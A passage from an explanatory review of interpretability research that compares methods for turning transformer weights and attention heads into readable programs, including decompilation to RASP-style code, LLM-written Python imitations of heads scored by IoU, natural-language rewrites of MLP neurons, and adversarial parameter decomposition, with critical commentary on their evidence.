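4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp == out)) # markers get nothing
6. logits2 = project(op=(out == end))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the string is 7 3 9. To keep the numbers small, let line 5 multiply by 10 and line 6 give the end marker a logit of 1. The scores in lines 1 and 3 are so large that softmax puts practically all the weight on matching positions.

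| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| `a1` | start | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 |
| `a2` | – | – | – | – | ½ start, ½ 7 | 3 | 9 | separator |
| Prediction | – | – | – | – | 7 | 3 | 9 | end |

Lines 1 and 2 record the previous token at each position. The start marker has no previous token, so it can read only itself. Lines 3 and 4 find an earlier position whose recorded token matches the current token, then fetch that position's own token. At position 6, the current token is 7. Only position 3 has a recorded token of 7, and its own token is 3, so `a2` is 3.

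The separator attends to positions with the note "start", which are 1 and 2, so `a2` is half start marker and half 7. Line 5 ignores markers and gives 7 a logit of 5, well above the end marker's 1. At position 8, the note "9" directs attention to the separator. Line 5 then contributes nothing, so the end marker's logit of 1 from line 6 is enough to end the answer.

This is an induction head, preceded by the head that supplies the information it uses. The pipeline found this pair automatically. Researchers had already found it in language models by hand, and theorists had predicted it for this task.

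### Which models decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task they tried every combination of 108 settings and kept the model that generalised best to longer inputs. Eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks had a model that generalised, and all eight models decompiled. Decompilation failed for the other three tasks, which were copying strings with repeated symbols, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition.

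For these eight tasks, Huang and colleagues list thirteen programs, some of them from a second architecture or an earlier point in training:

| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Match accuracy after pruning | Match accuracy of final program | Task accuracy of final program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary majority | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 2, 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
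| Three interleaved majorities | 4, 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Counting between two numbers | 1, 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Counting between two numbers | 2, 4 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Most frequent letter | 1, 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Most frequent letter | 4, 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sorting | 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 2, 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Copying, no repeated pair (earlier checkpoint) | 2, 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
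| Copying, no repeated token | 2, 1 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Reverse copying, no repeated token | 2, 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reverse copying, no repeated token | 4, 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Two of the final programs fall short of 90%, although each of those tasks has another program that passes. Huang and colleagues judge success after pruning, and the later steps allow some further loss. For instance, they may keep training the leftover tables until match accuracy drops below 91% of its value after pruning, so a program at 94% after pruning could fall to about 86%.

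The figures for copying without repeated tokens are hard to reconcile. The final program is right on practically every input, and the original model is right on at least 99% of inputs in every length range. Since they give the same answer whenever both are right, they should match on at least 98% of inputs, but the reported match is 94%. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The exact translations of the two models for the most frequent letter have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, but both models reduce to the same three-line program. One line averages all the tokens so far, another turns each letter's share into its logit, and the last applies softmax. The sorting program has five lines. Its head attends most to the smallest number above the current one, and its MLP selects the number that received the most weight.

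Huang and colleagues also trained models on 17 formal languages, sets of strings defined by a rule. At each position, the model has to mark every symbol that could legally come next, and a match requires agreement on every symbol at every position. For 14 of the languages, a model generalised to longer inputs, and nine of those models decompiled. No model decompiled for the other three languages. Three of the nine programs contain no attention. For strings of the form "aabbbcdde", for example, a table listing which letters can follow each letter is enough. These three programs count as successes for the pipeline but provide no evidence about attention heads.

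Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. Its head attends to everything equally, so it obtains each symbol's share of the sequence rather than its count. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as the unit. The MLP allows another "a" only while the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is below four times the share of the start marker. After four opening brackets, the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The difference then equals the limit, so the MLP does not allow another "a".

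### How much of the program comes from the model

The exact translation involves no fitting, since every table in it is a product of trained weights, but nearly every later step does. Pruning trains gates and constants to agree with the original model. The split MLPs are new networks, and the pipeline uses least squares to attach each primitive to the rest of the model. When it tidies the leftover tables, the pipeline trains them on the task itself, which rewards correct answers whether or not the original model gave them, and uses match accuracy only to determine when this training must stop.

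The failures suggest that the pipeline is not flexible enough to match every model regardless of its internal workings. Huang and colleagues tested it on six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones, and required a match only up to length 50. Three of the models could then be decompiled. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once the normalisation was linear, despite all the trainable constants.

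The programs are also fairly stable across repeated pruning and retraining. For 17 of 21 models, the structure from every pruning run that passed 90% either contained the published one or lay inside it, and for 10 of them every run gave the same program. Ten models retrained from different random starts to find the most frequent letter had seven different pruned structures but a single program. Results varied more for reverse copying, where nine decompiled models gave four programs.

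Every table in the copying program is a primitive, so the pipeline mainly chose from a small library when fitting it. The tables already showed the same diagonal and shifted-diagonal patterns before primitives replaced them, when the pipeline had only pushed their entries towards zeros and whole numbers. Those earlier patterns are better evidence about the mechanism than the 94% match.

The match is weak evidence about mechanism because the original model solves the task almost perfectly. An ordinary Python function that repeats the string, written without looking at the weights, would agree with the model on at least 99% of inputs and so pass the 90% rule. Distinguishing the two programs requires inputs on which they disagree, such as the string 7 3 7 9. The Python function copies it correctly. The extracted program, after writing the first 7, finds the note "7" at both 3 and 9 and gives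 them equal logits. If the trained model also gives 3 and 9 similar logits, that would support the extracted program over the Python function.

Readability is also limited. Across all the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLPs. The rest are tables and charts that a person has to interpret. Huang and colleagues interpret these carefully, but match accuracy measures the operation, not their written explanation of it.

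Even a correct program describes only one model at one point in training. In a model trained to copy strings with no repeated pair of tokens, an earlier checkpoint matched pairs by adding two selectors, one for the current token and one for the token before it. By the end of training, accuracy was about the same, but an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into a joint code, and a single selector compared the codes.

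### Failures and limits

Huang and colleagues treat the failures on models that don't generalise as a finding about transformers rather than a defect in the method. They argue that such models probably rely on heuristics that no short program can express, so there is no such program to extract. This is plausible, and it fits their observation that most of these models stay densely connected after pruning, even with the original normalisation. But it also makes the claim harder to refute, because a failed extraction counts as support for it whenever the model generalises badly.

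The five languages that models learned but the pipeline could not decompile are therefore the more informative failures. According to earlier theory, one of them has no program in C-RASP, a restricted dialect linked to length generalisation, so that failure was expected. Another is the bracket language with a depth limit of three. The pipeline found programs for depths two, four and twelve, and it would be odd if only depth three lacked one. That model failed when its normalisation was made linear, so the method may well be at fault. Huang and colleagues accept that this can happen but consider it uncommon.

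Generalising and decompiling are also less closely linked than the main results suggest. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight tasks from different random starts. All ten models for copying without repeated pairs generalised, but only seven decompiled. For the interleaved majorities, two decompiled even though none generalised.

All the models have at most four layers and vectors of at most 256 numbers, and each was trained on one synthetic task. They also use absolute position encodings, which give every position its own vector. With rotary encodings, the table entry for two tokens would depend on the distance between them, and the four-term split above would no longer hold. Large vocabularies are another obstacle, because a table for 150 tokens has 22,500 entries, while one for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion.

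In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that a large language model as a whole probably can't be decompiled into a short program, but that it may contain short subprograms. Induction heads are their main reason for thinking so. They leave testing this to future work.

### Transformers that are readable from the start

Making the model readable from the start avoids the problem of extraction. *Tracr* compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. The condition in each `select` becomes an attention matrix, and functions with finitely many inputs become lookup tables. Since the right program is known in advance, compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods, and several projects have tried to recover the programs from the weights. Success on compiled models may not carry over to ordinary ones, because nothing pushes training towards weights as orderly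 as a compiler's.

Friedman and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 with Transformer Programs. As *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains, they constrained a transformer so that anything it learned through ordinary gradient training would correspond to a readable program, then converted the trained model into code. In one example, a head counts how often the current digit occurs in the input, and an MLP becomes a function that returns 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise.

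The Discrete Transformer of Zhang, Bi and colleagues (*Weights to Code*, 2026) separates fetching values from calculation more strictly. Its attention heads can only fetch values. Each head compares one number at the reading position with one number at every other position, taking into account the distance between the positions, and training forces it to select a single position. A typical head becomes an instruction such as "copy the value from the previous token". The MLPs do all the calculation, so someone extracting the algorithm has little to analyse in the attention.

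When the readable program is the model itself, fidelity in the usual sense does not need measuring, because the code and the network follow the same steps and agree on every input, apart from rounding or conversion mistakes. The open questions are whether the constrained model performs as well as an unconstrained one and whether anyone can follow the code. The function that returns 4 is exact, but a reader still has to work out what the 4 is for. The exact D-RASP translation reproduces the linearised model perfectly, but its 16 million lines explain very little, which is the same problem on a much larger scale.

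A readable model also does not show how an existing model works. Someone could train a Discrete Transformer to imitate an ordinary transformer and then read off the Discrete Transformer's program, but the two models would agree only in their outputs, as with a model copied by querying the original.

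## Writing Python programs that imitate the heads of language models

Huang and colleagues calculate their programs from a model's weights, which makes a large vocabulary a serious obstacle. Hayes and colleagues instead have a language model write Python programs that imitate each head's recorded patterns. This works on models with three billion parameters. But because the method doesn't use the weights, the case for a program depends on how closely its patterns match the head's and how well the model performs with the program in it.

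The study covers four models. BERT-base reads text in both directions and learned by filling in missing words. GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B predict the next token.

### From recorded patterns to code

Hayes and colleagues take their sample texts from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, because plain text makes a single head's behavior easier to isolate. They record each head's attention patterns, keep the strongest 2.5% of the weights, and list these as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. One sample prompt lists the weights of a head in GPT-2's first layer for a sentence that begins "He followed me everywhere!" "He" attends to itself with a weight of 1.000, while the final full stop attends to itself with a weight of 0.968 and to the exclamation mark with a weight of 0.022.

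The prompt asks for a function that takes a sentence and returns its tokens and a square matrix. Each row must sum to 1, and in the next-token models no token may read from a later one. The prompt also suggests what to look for: positional habits such as reading the previous token, grammatical ones such as reading the main word of a phrase, or a mixture. A function for "attend to the previous token" takes only a few lines:

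```
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1              # nothing earlier to read
    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i-1] = 1        # read the previous token
    return tokens, A
```

Other programs use software that analyses grammar. *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, a project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li from August 2025, includes a program that links each word to the words that depend on it grammatically. The program assumes that every word is exactly one token, so a word that splits into two tokens shifts all the later links by one place. The newer prompt supplies helper functions that align words with tokens.

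A function that fails to run scores zero. For the rest, Hayes and colleagues compare the predicted patterns with the real ones, then show the language model the sentences on which its function did best and worst and ask for one revision. The version that does better on held-out stories becomes the program for that head. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote most or all of the programs (the appendix also names GPT-4o). Hayes and colleagues obtained 1,664 programs, one for every head in the four models, from fewer than 4,000 candidates. This cost about $150, or about nine cents per head.

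### Scoring a program by its overlap with the head

The score is intersection over union (IoU), the sum of the entrywise minima of two patterns divided by the sum of their entrywise maxima:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Here *A* is the real pattern and *Â* the program's. For the toy head that reads "the cat sat", the previous-token program does as follows:

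| Token that reads | Real weights | Program's weights | Sum of minima | Sum of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 0.731, 0.269, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.731 | 1.269 |
| sat | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 1.335 |
| Total | | | 2.396 | 3.604 |

The IoU is 2.396 / 3.604, or 0.66. A round of feedback would show that the real head also attends to the current token, which the program never does. Suppose the revised program puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token and 0.3 on the current one. The minima then add up to 2.879 and the maxima to 3.121, so the IoU rises to 0.92.

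IoU is a harsher measure than the share of weight placed correctly. Every row sums to 1 in both patterns, so the minima and maxima in a row add up to 2. If the program puts a share *o* of the total weight in the right place, the IoU is *o* / (2 − *o*). The first program has 80% of the weight right and scores 0.66. A score of 0.5 would mean that two thirds of the weight is right.

On a text this short, spreading the weight evenly over all the available tokens scores 0.68, slightly better than the previous-token program, because each row has so few available tokens. That advantage disappears in longer texts. If a head reads from a single token in each row of a 100-token text, even spreading scores about 0.03. Hayes and colleagues use even spreading and two kinds of random pattern as baselines, and the best programs beat all three in every model.

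### How closely the programs match

Each head could end up with either of two programs. One is the program written from that head's own patterns. The other is the best scorer among all the programs written for the model's heads, and Hayes and colleagues use this one for their main results. They report its average score twice, with different values:

| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Head's own program, appendix |
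|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | not reported | not reported |

All of these values are mean IoU on TinyStories, and the study does not explain why the two columns differ for the best program. The appendix values are probably safer to cite for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, because the main text uses them in reporting that choosing the best program adds 0.15 and 0.39.

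Hayes and colleagues also changed the abstract. In June 2026 they claimed an average IoU above 75% for the three next-token models, and they now claim a median "as high as 70%". If no model's median is above 0.70, Llama-3B can average 0.79 only if the better half of its heads averages at least 0.88. That is possible, but in the appendix they describe Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and contrast them with stronger matches in GPT-2.

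This matters for one of the study's conclusions, that larger models are easier to describe. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a model with more heads can give each one a narrower job. But a model with 704 heads also has 704 programs to choose from, against 144 for GPT-2, and the highest of 704 scores will tend to beat the highest of 144 even if the heads are no simpler. (TinyLlama and Llama-3B have similar numbers of heads, so this would not explain the difference between those two.)

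The programs match BERT's heads worst. Most of the heads score low, and the good matches are scattered. BERT's heads can attend in both directions, which allows many more patterns. In one case, the program produced a diagonal stripe, where each token attends to itself, that was absent from the real head.

The best program for a head was one written for a different head in 138 of 144 cases for GPT-2 (95.8%) and 703 of 704 for TinyLlama (99.9%). Hayes and colleagues think this suggests that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. They are probably right, but the result also means that having a language model study a particular head contributes little to the final description of that head. In TinyLlama, the programs written for each head average only 0.28 when applied to that head, which corresponds to about 44% of the weight in the right place.

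These general programs mostly do simple things. When Hayes and colleagues had the language model sort them into six categories, programs that attend mainly to the first token dominated GPT-2's early layers, and grammatical programs were more common in the middle layers. A few recurring programs cover nearly all of Llama-3B's heads. Many of these heads have attention sinks, and a program that attends only to the sink can get a high IoU while missing the rest of the pattern. Hayes and colleagues caution that heads in the same category may behave quite differently on other tokens.

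All the programs were fitted to TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories. Luger and colleagues note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that a head's behaviour on broad data can look quite different from its behaviour on a specific dataset. A high IoU on TinyStories may therefore not hold for legal text or computer code.

### Running the programs inside the models

For the substitution test, Hayes and colleagues replace heads in order of how well their programs fit, starting with the best. They first measure perplexity on TinyStories. According to the June abstract, replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% across the three models. In the current version, the figure is "as low as" 16%, which reads more like a best case. A 16% rise in perplexity adds ln 1.16, or about 0.15, to the cross-entropy loss.

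They compare this with two ways of damaging the same heads in the same order. The first gives each head a random program from a different category, which increases perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads. The second sets each head's output to zero. This does less damage than the wrong programs but, in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, more than the chosen programs at every level tested.

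The wrong-category control is weak despite its dramatic result, because a wrong program does worse than no program. Sinks probably explain this, because their value vectors are so short. If a program moves the weight from a sink to an ordinary word, the head's trained OV part passes on a vector several times as long, so the head adds something large and irrelevant. Beating this control shows that the pattern can do harm, but it doesn't show that the right program captures what the head does. The categories also overlap more than Hayes and colleagues intended. None of the three models meets their limit of 0.4 on the IoU between the average patterns of different categories.

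Deletion is the more informative comparison, and here the results depend on the model and the measure:

| Model | Perplexity on TinyStories | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Programs better at every level tested | Nearly the same until about half of heads |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | The same below about a quarter of heads, then programs better | Nearly the same until about a third of heads |
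| Llama-3B | Programs better at every level tested | Programs better, with no such overlap reported |

The question-answering column comes from six multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy, Social IQA and COPA. They cover science, everyday physics, social situations, and cause and effect, so they test the programs on material very different from the stories used to produce them. Hayes and colleagues report that they can replace up to 30 or 40% of a model's heads without a significant drop in performance.

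Each benchmark has only 200 questions, however. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 7 points higher or lower than the measured one. Because both versions of a model answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is somewhat more precise. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 40 of the 200, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. A real loss of 5 points on one benchmark could still go unnoticed. Averaging all six helps, since 1,200 questions bring the standard error of a single score down to about 1.4 points.

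On some of these benchmarks, a small model that starts not far above chance can also lose most of its ability without losing many points. Guessing gives 50% on PIQA and COPA, which offer two answers per question, and about 25% on ARC-Easy, where most questions have four. With a quarter of its heads running wrong-category programs, Llama-3B scored close to chance, with 48% on PIQA and 26% on ARC-Easy.

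### Whether the programs capture 30 to 40% of heads

Hayes and colleagues conclude from the benchmark results that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30 to 40% of heads. The deletion results make this hard to accept for two of the three models. In GPT-2, deleting the half of the heads whose programs fit best gives about the same benchmark scores as replacing those heads with programs, so the scores aren't evidence that the programs captured the heads' roles. The same is true in TinyLlama for roughly the first third of heads replaced. Perplexity in TinyLlama is also similar for programs and deletion until about a quarter of the heads are gone.

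Hayes and colleagues think the first heads they replace are largely attention sinks that can be removed with little effect, and that the advantage of programs comes from the heads replaced later. When a model's benchmark score improves slightly after a few replacements, they suggest the cause may be similar to pruning, in which removing unneeded parts sometimes helps.

The order of replacement adds to the problem because the "30 to 40%" are the heads with the highest IoU. These are the easiest to describe, so they provide little evidence about the rest. Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of heads have an IoU below 0.6, and they attribute the drop in accuracy at higher levels of replacement mainly to these heads.

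Even a program that works perfectly does not capture a head's whole "functional role". The program supplies the attention pattern, but the trained OV part, which holds half of the head's weights in GPT-2, still determines what the head passes on. A program that reads from the previous token could belong to a head that copies that token, suppresses it, or records its part of speech, and the Python code would not show which.

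The study's perplexity results are better evidence than its benchmark claim. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raises perplexity less than deleting them at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, the same is true once replacement reaches heads whose deletion substantially raises perplexity, so the programs must be preserving something that the model uses. Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads with programs of varying quality and found a strong negative correlation between IoU and the resulting rise in perplexity. If this held for every kind of head, IoU would be an easy way to predict which substitutions are safe.

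Strong attention sinks confound this correlation, though. Heads that have them tend to have high IoU, because their patterns are simple, and removing them tends to have little effect on the model's performance. These two tendencies alone would produce a negative correlation, even if IoU were unrelated to whether a program can replace a head. Comparing the performance lost when a program replaces each head with the performance lost when that head is deleted would help separate the two explanations.

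### A fixed pattern as a stricter comparison

Setting a head's output to zero may also be too weak a baseline. If a model begins every text with the same start token, the causal mask lets that token read only itself, so its value vector is the same in every text. A head that always reads from this token adds the same vector at every position, and later layers may have come to rely on that vector during training. Zeroing the head removes the vector, while a program that always reads from the first token restores it, because the OV part is still in place. The program therefore beats zeroing without responding to the text.

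Comparing the programs with a fixed attention pattern would show how much of their advantage is of this kind. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) had already built such a control in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* for BERT and the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts, position by position, and used that average in place of the head's own pattern for every input. Then they trained a small classifier on the altered model's internal vectors and compared its scores with those of a classifier trained on the intact model.

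With every pattern fixed, scores on six language tasks fell by an average of 8% in relative terms. Fixing only half of the patterns, chosen as the ones the model depended on least, usually made no major difference. For RoBERTa-base, with all heads altered, four of the tasks came out as follows:

| Patterns | Judging grammar (CoLA) | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Finding names (NER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
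| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Fixed average | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| All zeros | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

In finding names, the fixed average recovers about nine tenths of the performance lost by deletion, even though it ignores the words entirely. It recovers only a quarter in inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). So on some tasks a replacement can do much better than deletion just by having roughly the right shape.

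These numbers do not transfer directly to Llama-3B. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier for each altered model, which can compensate for some of the damage, and none of their models predicts the next token. They also found that stronger models lost more when the patterns were fixed. But the comparison would be easy to run on the Python programs. It would be most useful for the grammatical ones, which are meant to follow the structure of each sentence and so should do better than an average pattern that is the same for every sentence.

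### Replacing every pattern in a small transformer

A person can also build readable patterns by hand. Musat (2024) trained small transformers with twelve layers of one head each to follow chains of references. An example in words is "Alice lives in Berlin, Frank lives with Alice, Larry lives with Frank, Peter lives with Larry, and Rose lives with Peter. Where does Rose live?" The transformers worked on a simplified version with arbitrary symbols.

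Musat plotted the attention patterns, guessed each head's rule by eye, and built a matrix to match. If a head seemed to do nothing useful, the matrix made every token read equally from all positions or only from itself. If a head seemed to carry information, the matrix gave a weight of 1 to the position specified by the rule and 0 to all others. For each head, Musat chose the simplest rule that kept the model's mean squared error below 0.05.

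With all the hand-built patterns in place at once, the error rose from under 0.01 but stayed below 0.05. Musat then removed the remaining useful connections one at a time, and the error jumped to between 0.17 and 0.89. This test is more complete than the one on language models because it leaves out no hard heads and checks that each connection in the description is needed. But it uses a toy task with patterns so clean that a person can read them off a plot.

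The heads that read from the previous position were an exception. When Musat made their attention uniform, the error rose only to between 0.05 and 0.1. Musat suggests that these heads contribute little to the output directly and instead enable information to flow in later layers. That would explain the small effect, because a later head, as in the copying program, uses the earlier head's information about the previous token only to determine where to read. Once someone has fixed the later head's pattern by hand, it no longer needs that information.

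Once a Python program sets a later head's attention pattern from the text, any earlier head that only influenced that pattern no longer affects the result, so the program imitating the earlier head could be wrong without consequence. Replacing many patterns together can therefore hide errors that would be visible if each were replaced alone, although the errors of separate programs can also add up.

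### Plain English in place of a feedforward layer

Hayes and colleagues prefer code partly because prose can't be run as a program. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran prose descriptions by having a language model read them and predict what the described part would do. They worked on an MLP (feedforward layer) in Pythia-160M, a small language model.

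Paulo and Belrose began by approximating the layer with a transcoder, a wider MLP in which only a few neurons are active at a time, because such neurons are usually easier to describe. An automated pipeline wrote a short explanation of each neuron, such as "male pronouns". A second language model then received the explanation and a passage of text, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token fitted the explanation. They converted these ratings into activations, fed them through the rest of the transcoder, and measured the loss of the whole model.

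Replacing the transcoder's neurons with their English descriptions increased the loss by about as much as replacing the transcoder's output with zeros. Replacing randomly chosen neurons, rather than those with the best explanations, gave a worse result than zeros. Descriptions of the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results. These used a sparse autoencoder, which, much like a transcoder, breaks a vector into a few active features.

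The main difficulty is that each neuron is inactive on almost every token. Suppose a neuron activates on 1 token in 1,000, and the simulator activates on all of these but also on 1% of the others. Over 100,000 tokens, the simulator will activate correctly 100 times and falsely 999 times, so about 91% of its activations will be false. Yet on a balanced test of 100 tokens that activate the neuron and 100 that don't, it would be right 99.5% of the time. When selecting neurons, Paulo and Belrose scored explanations with a balanced test of this size, which can't reveal the problem.

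The ratings were matched to each neuron's real distribution of activations to limit false activations. If a neuron is active on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of ratings produce any activation, and the highest rating gets the highest value. Without this step, the loss was much worse. The step needs a large sample because a rare neuron may be active only once or twice in a thousand tokens. Using 1,000 samples gave much worse results than using 10,000.

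Paulo and Belrose expect that 100,000 samples might bring the descriptions above the zero baseline, partly because results improved at both sample sizes when they took each neuron's distribution from the test prompts. This method uses information about the real activations that the descriptions are supposed to predict, so it may overstate what the descriptions alone could achieve. They conclude that beating the zero baseline by a substantial margin will take more detailed explanations.

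## Splitting attention weights into simple parts that can be switched off

Hayes and colleagues write one program per head, which assumes that each head has its own function. If several heads share a function, each program describes only part of it. A head may also have several functions, which its one program then has to combine. Researchers have found signs of both, and some now split the weight matrices into parts much smaller than heads, most of which the model doesn't need on any given input.

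### Jobs spread over heads, and heads with several jobs

In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues built an extended transcoder that imitates one attention layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each of its 100,000 features detects one kind of information at a token and moves it to other tokens along a learned mixture of the layer's attention patterns. To measure the effect of tying each feature to a single head, they built a second version in which every feature had to use one head's pattern. At the same mean squared error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

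The mixture has more parameters, so it might have done slightly better even if every job belonged to one head. Jermyn and colleagues call the result a "moderate update" towards shared jobs, and they ask readers to treat the text like early results at a lab meeting. To look for sharing between layers, they also trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so they may just pick up the same information without their heads working together.

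The extended transcoder doesn't explain why a head attends where it does, because it takes its attention patterns from the original model. Jermyn and colleagues consider this the core remaining problem. They tried to rebuild the patterns from pairs of simple query and key features but couldn't match them closely with a reasonable number of active features.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular value decomposition to look for several functions in one attention head of GPT-2 small, head 9.6. This method writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts whose directions are at right angles to one another. Head 9.6 helps the model answer "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John. One of its directions separates names, which have an average score of 3.5, from action words such as "gave", which average −4.4. Another responds to the first token of any text, and a third picks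 out people.

When Ahmad and colleagues kept only about 9% of the directions across the whole model, KL divergence on the Mary-and-John task was 0.21, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. They acknowledge having no formal justification for assuming that these directions correspond to real subroutines. A head's subroutines need not be orthogonal, and there may be more of them than the matrix has dimensions.

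### Rank-one parts and a remainder

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid both restrictions. Their method, developed mainly at the AI company Goodfire, is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c v_c^{\top} u_c + \Delta$$

Each part $v_c^{\top} u_c$ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest nonzero kind. For an input *x*, it adds $(x \cdot v_c)\,u_c$ to the output, which is $u_c$ scaled by how far *x* points along $v_c$. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the parts leave out, so the parts and Δ always add up exactly to the trained matrix. Training keeps Δ small, and the model's outputs should stay the same with or without it.

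A second network predicts, for every part and every token, an importance *g* between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the part has to stay, and 0 means that one can remove it. During training, VPD multiplies each part by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. A part with an importance of 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 to 1, and a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength at all. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

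Training then adjusts the parts and the predictor to keep the KL divergence between the original and the masked model low, both for random values of *r* and for values that a search has picked to make the divergence high. Training also favors having few parts important on each token, and it penalizes one part that is important half the time slightly more than two parts that are each important a quarter of the time. Without this extra penalty, one rank-one part could combine two unrelated jobs.

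The predictor's eight layers alone have about 400 million parameters, judging by their published dimensions, while the language model it helps to explain has 67 million in total. At each token, the predictor can also use activations from later tokens, which the language model can't.

### Why the order and choice of removals matter

Suppose a matrix turns (*s*, *t*) into (2*s*, 3*t*), so the input (1, 0) gives (2, 0). A faithful split has two parts: A, which outputs (2*s*, 0), and B, which outputs (0, 3*t*). On this input, B contributes nothing at any strength. Now suppose we keep A but split B into C, which outputs (0, 3*s*), and D, which outputs (0, 3*t* − 3*s*). The parts still add up to the original matrix, but on this input C contributes (0, 3) and D contributes (0, −3).

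| Treatment of every part except A | Error with B | Error with C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them all | 0 | 0 |
| Give each a random strength from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 on average |
| Choose the most damaging strengths | 0 | 3 |

Removing everything except A makes the two splits look equally good. But VPD would have to count C and D as important, because neither can be removed without the other. The second split therefore needs three important parts and the first needs only one, so the penalty on important parts favours the first split.

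Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme way to cheat. For each text in the training data, one could invent a part that produces the right output on that text and label it important only there. Keeping only the important parts would reproduce every output perfectly, but the parts would form a lookup table unrelated to the model's own computation. Switching on parts invented for other texts would reveal this by spoiling the outputs.

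Random strengths can miss faults that depend on a particular combination of strengths. If 100 parts each add 0.1 to an output and another 100 each subtract 0.1, random strengths typically cause an error of about 0.4, because most of the contributions cancel. Removing only the 100 negative parts causes an error of 10. VPD therefore uses gradient ascent to search for damaging combinations, repeatedly adjusting the strengths in the direction that increases the KL divergence.

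The same arithmetic shows why requiring robustness to every combination may be too strict. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, in which case each idle circuit adds a little noise. This noise normally cancels out, but a search could keep all the positive noise and remove the rest. To prevent fine-tuning to individual texts, the evaluation applies one set of *r* values to a whole batch, so the search has to find faults that many texts share.

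The search for damaging combinations is new in VPD. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and tested it on toy models. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, used an importance predictor and random removals. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the search, damaging combinations could make the output worse than random guessing.

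A single prediction shows how much the choice of test matters in a real model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for small sets of parts that keep this prediction, first without testing any partial or selective removals, then with both random and damaging ones. The probabilities of "her" were:

| Parts kept at full strength | All others removed | Others at random strengths | Most damaging strengths found |
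|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

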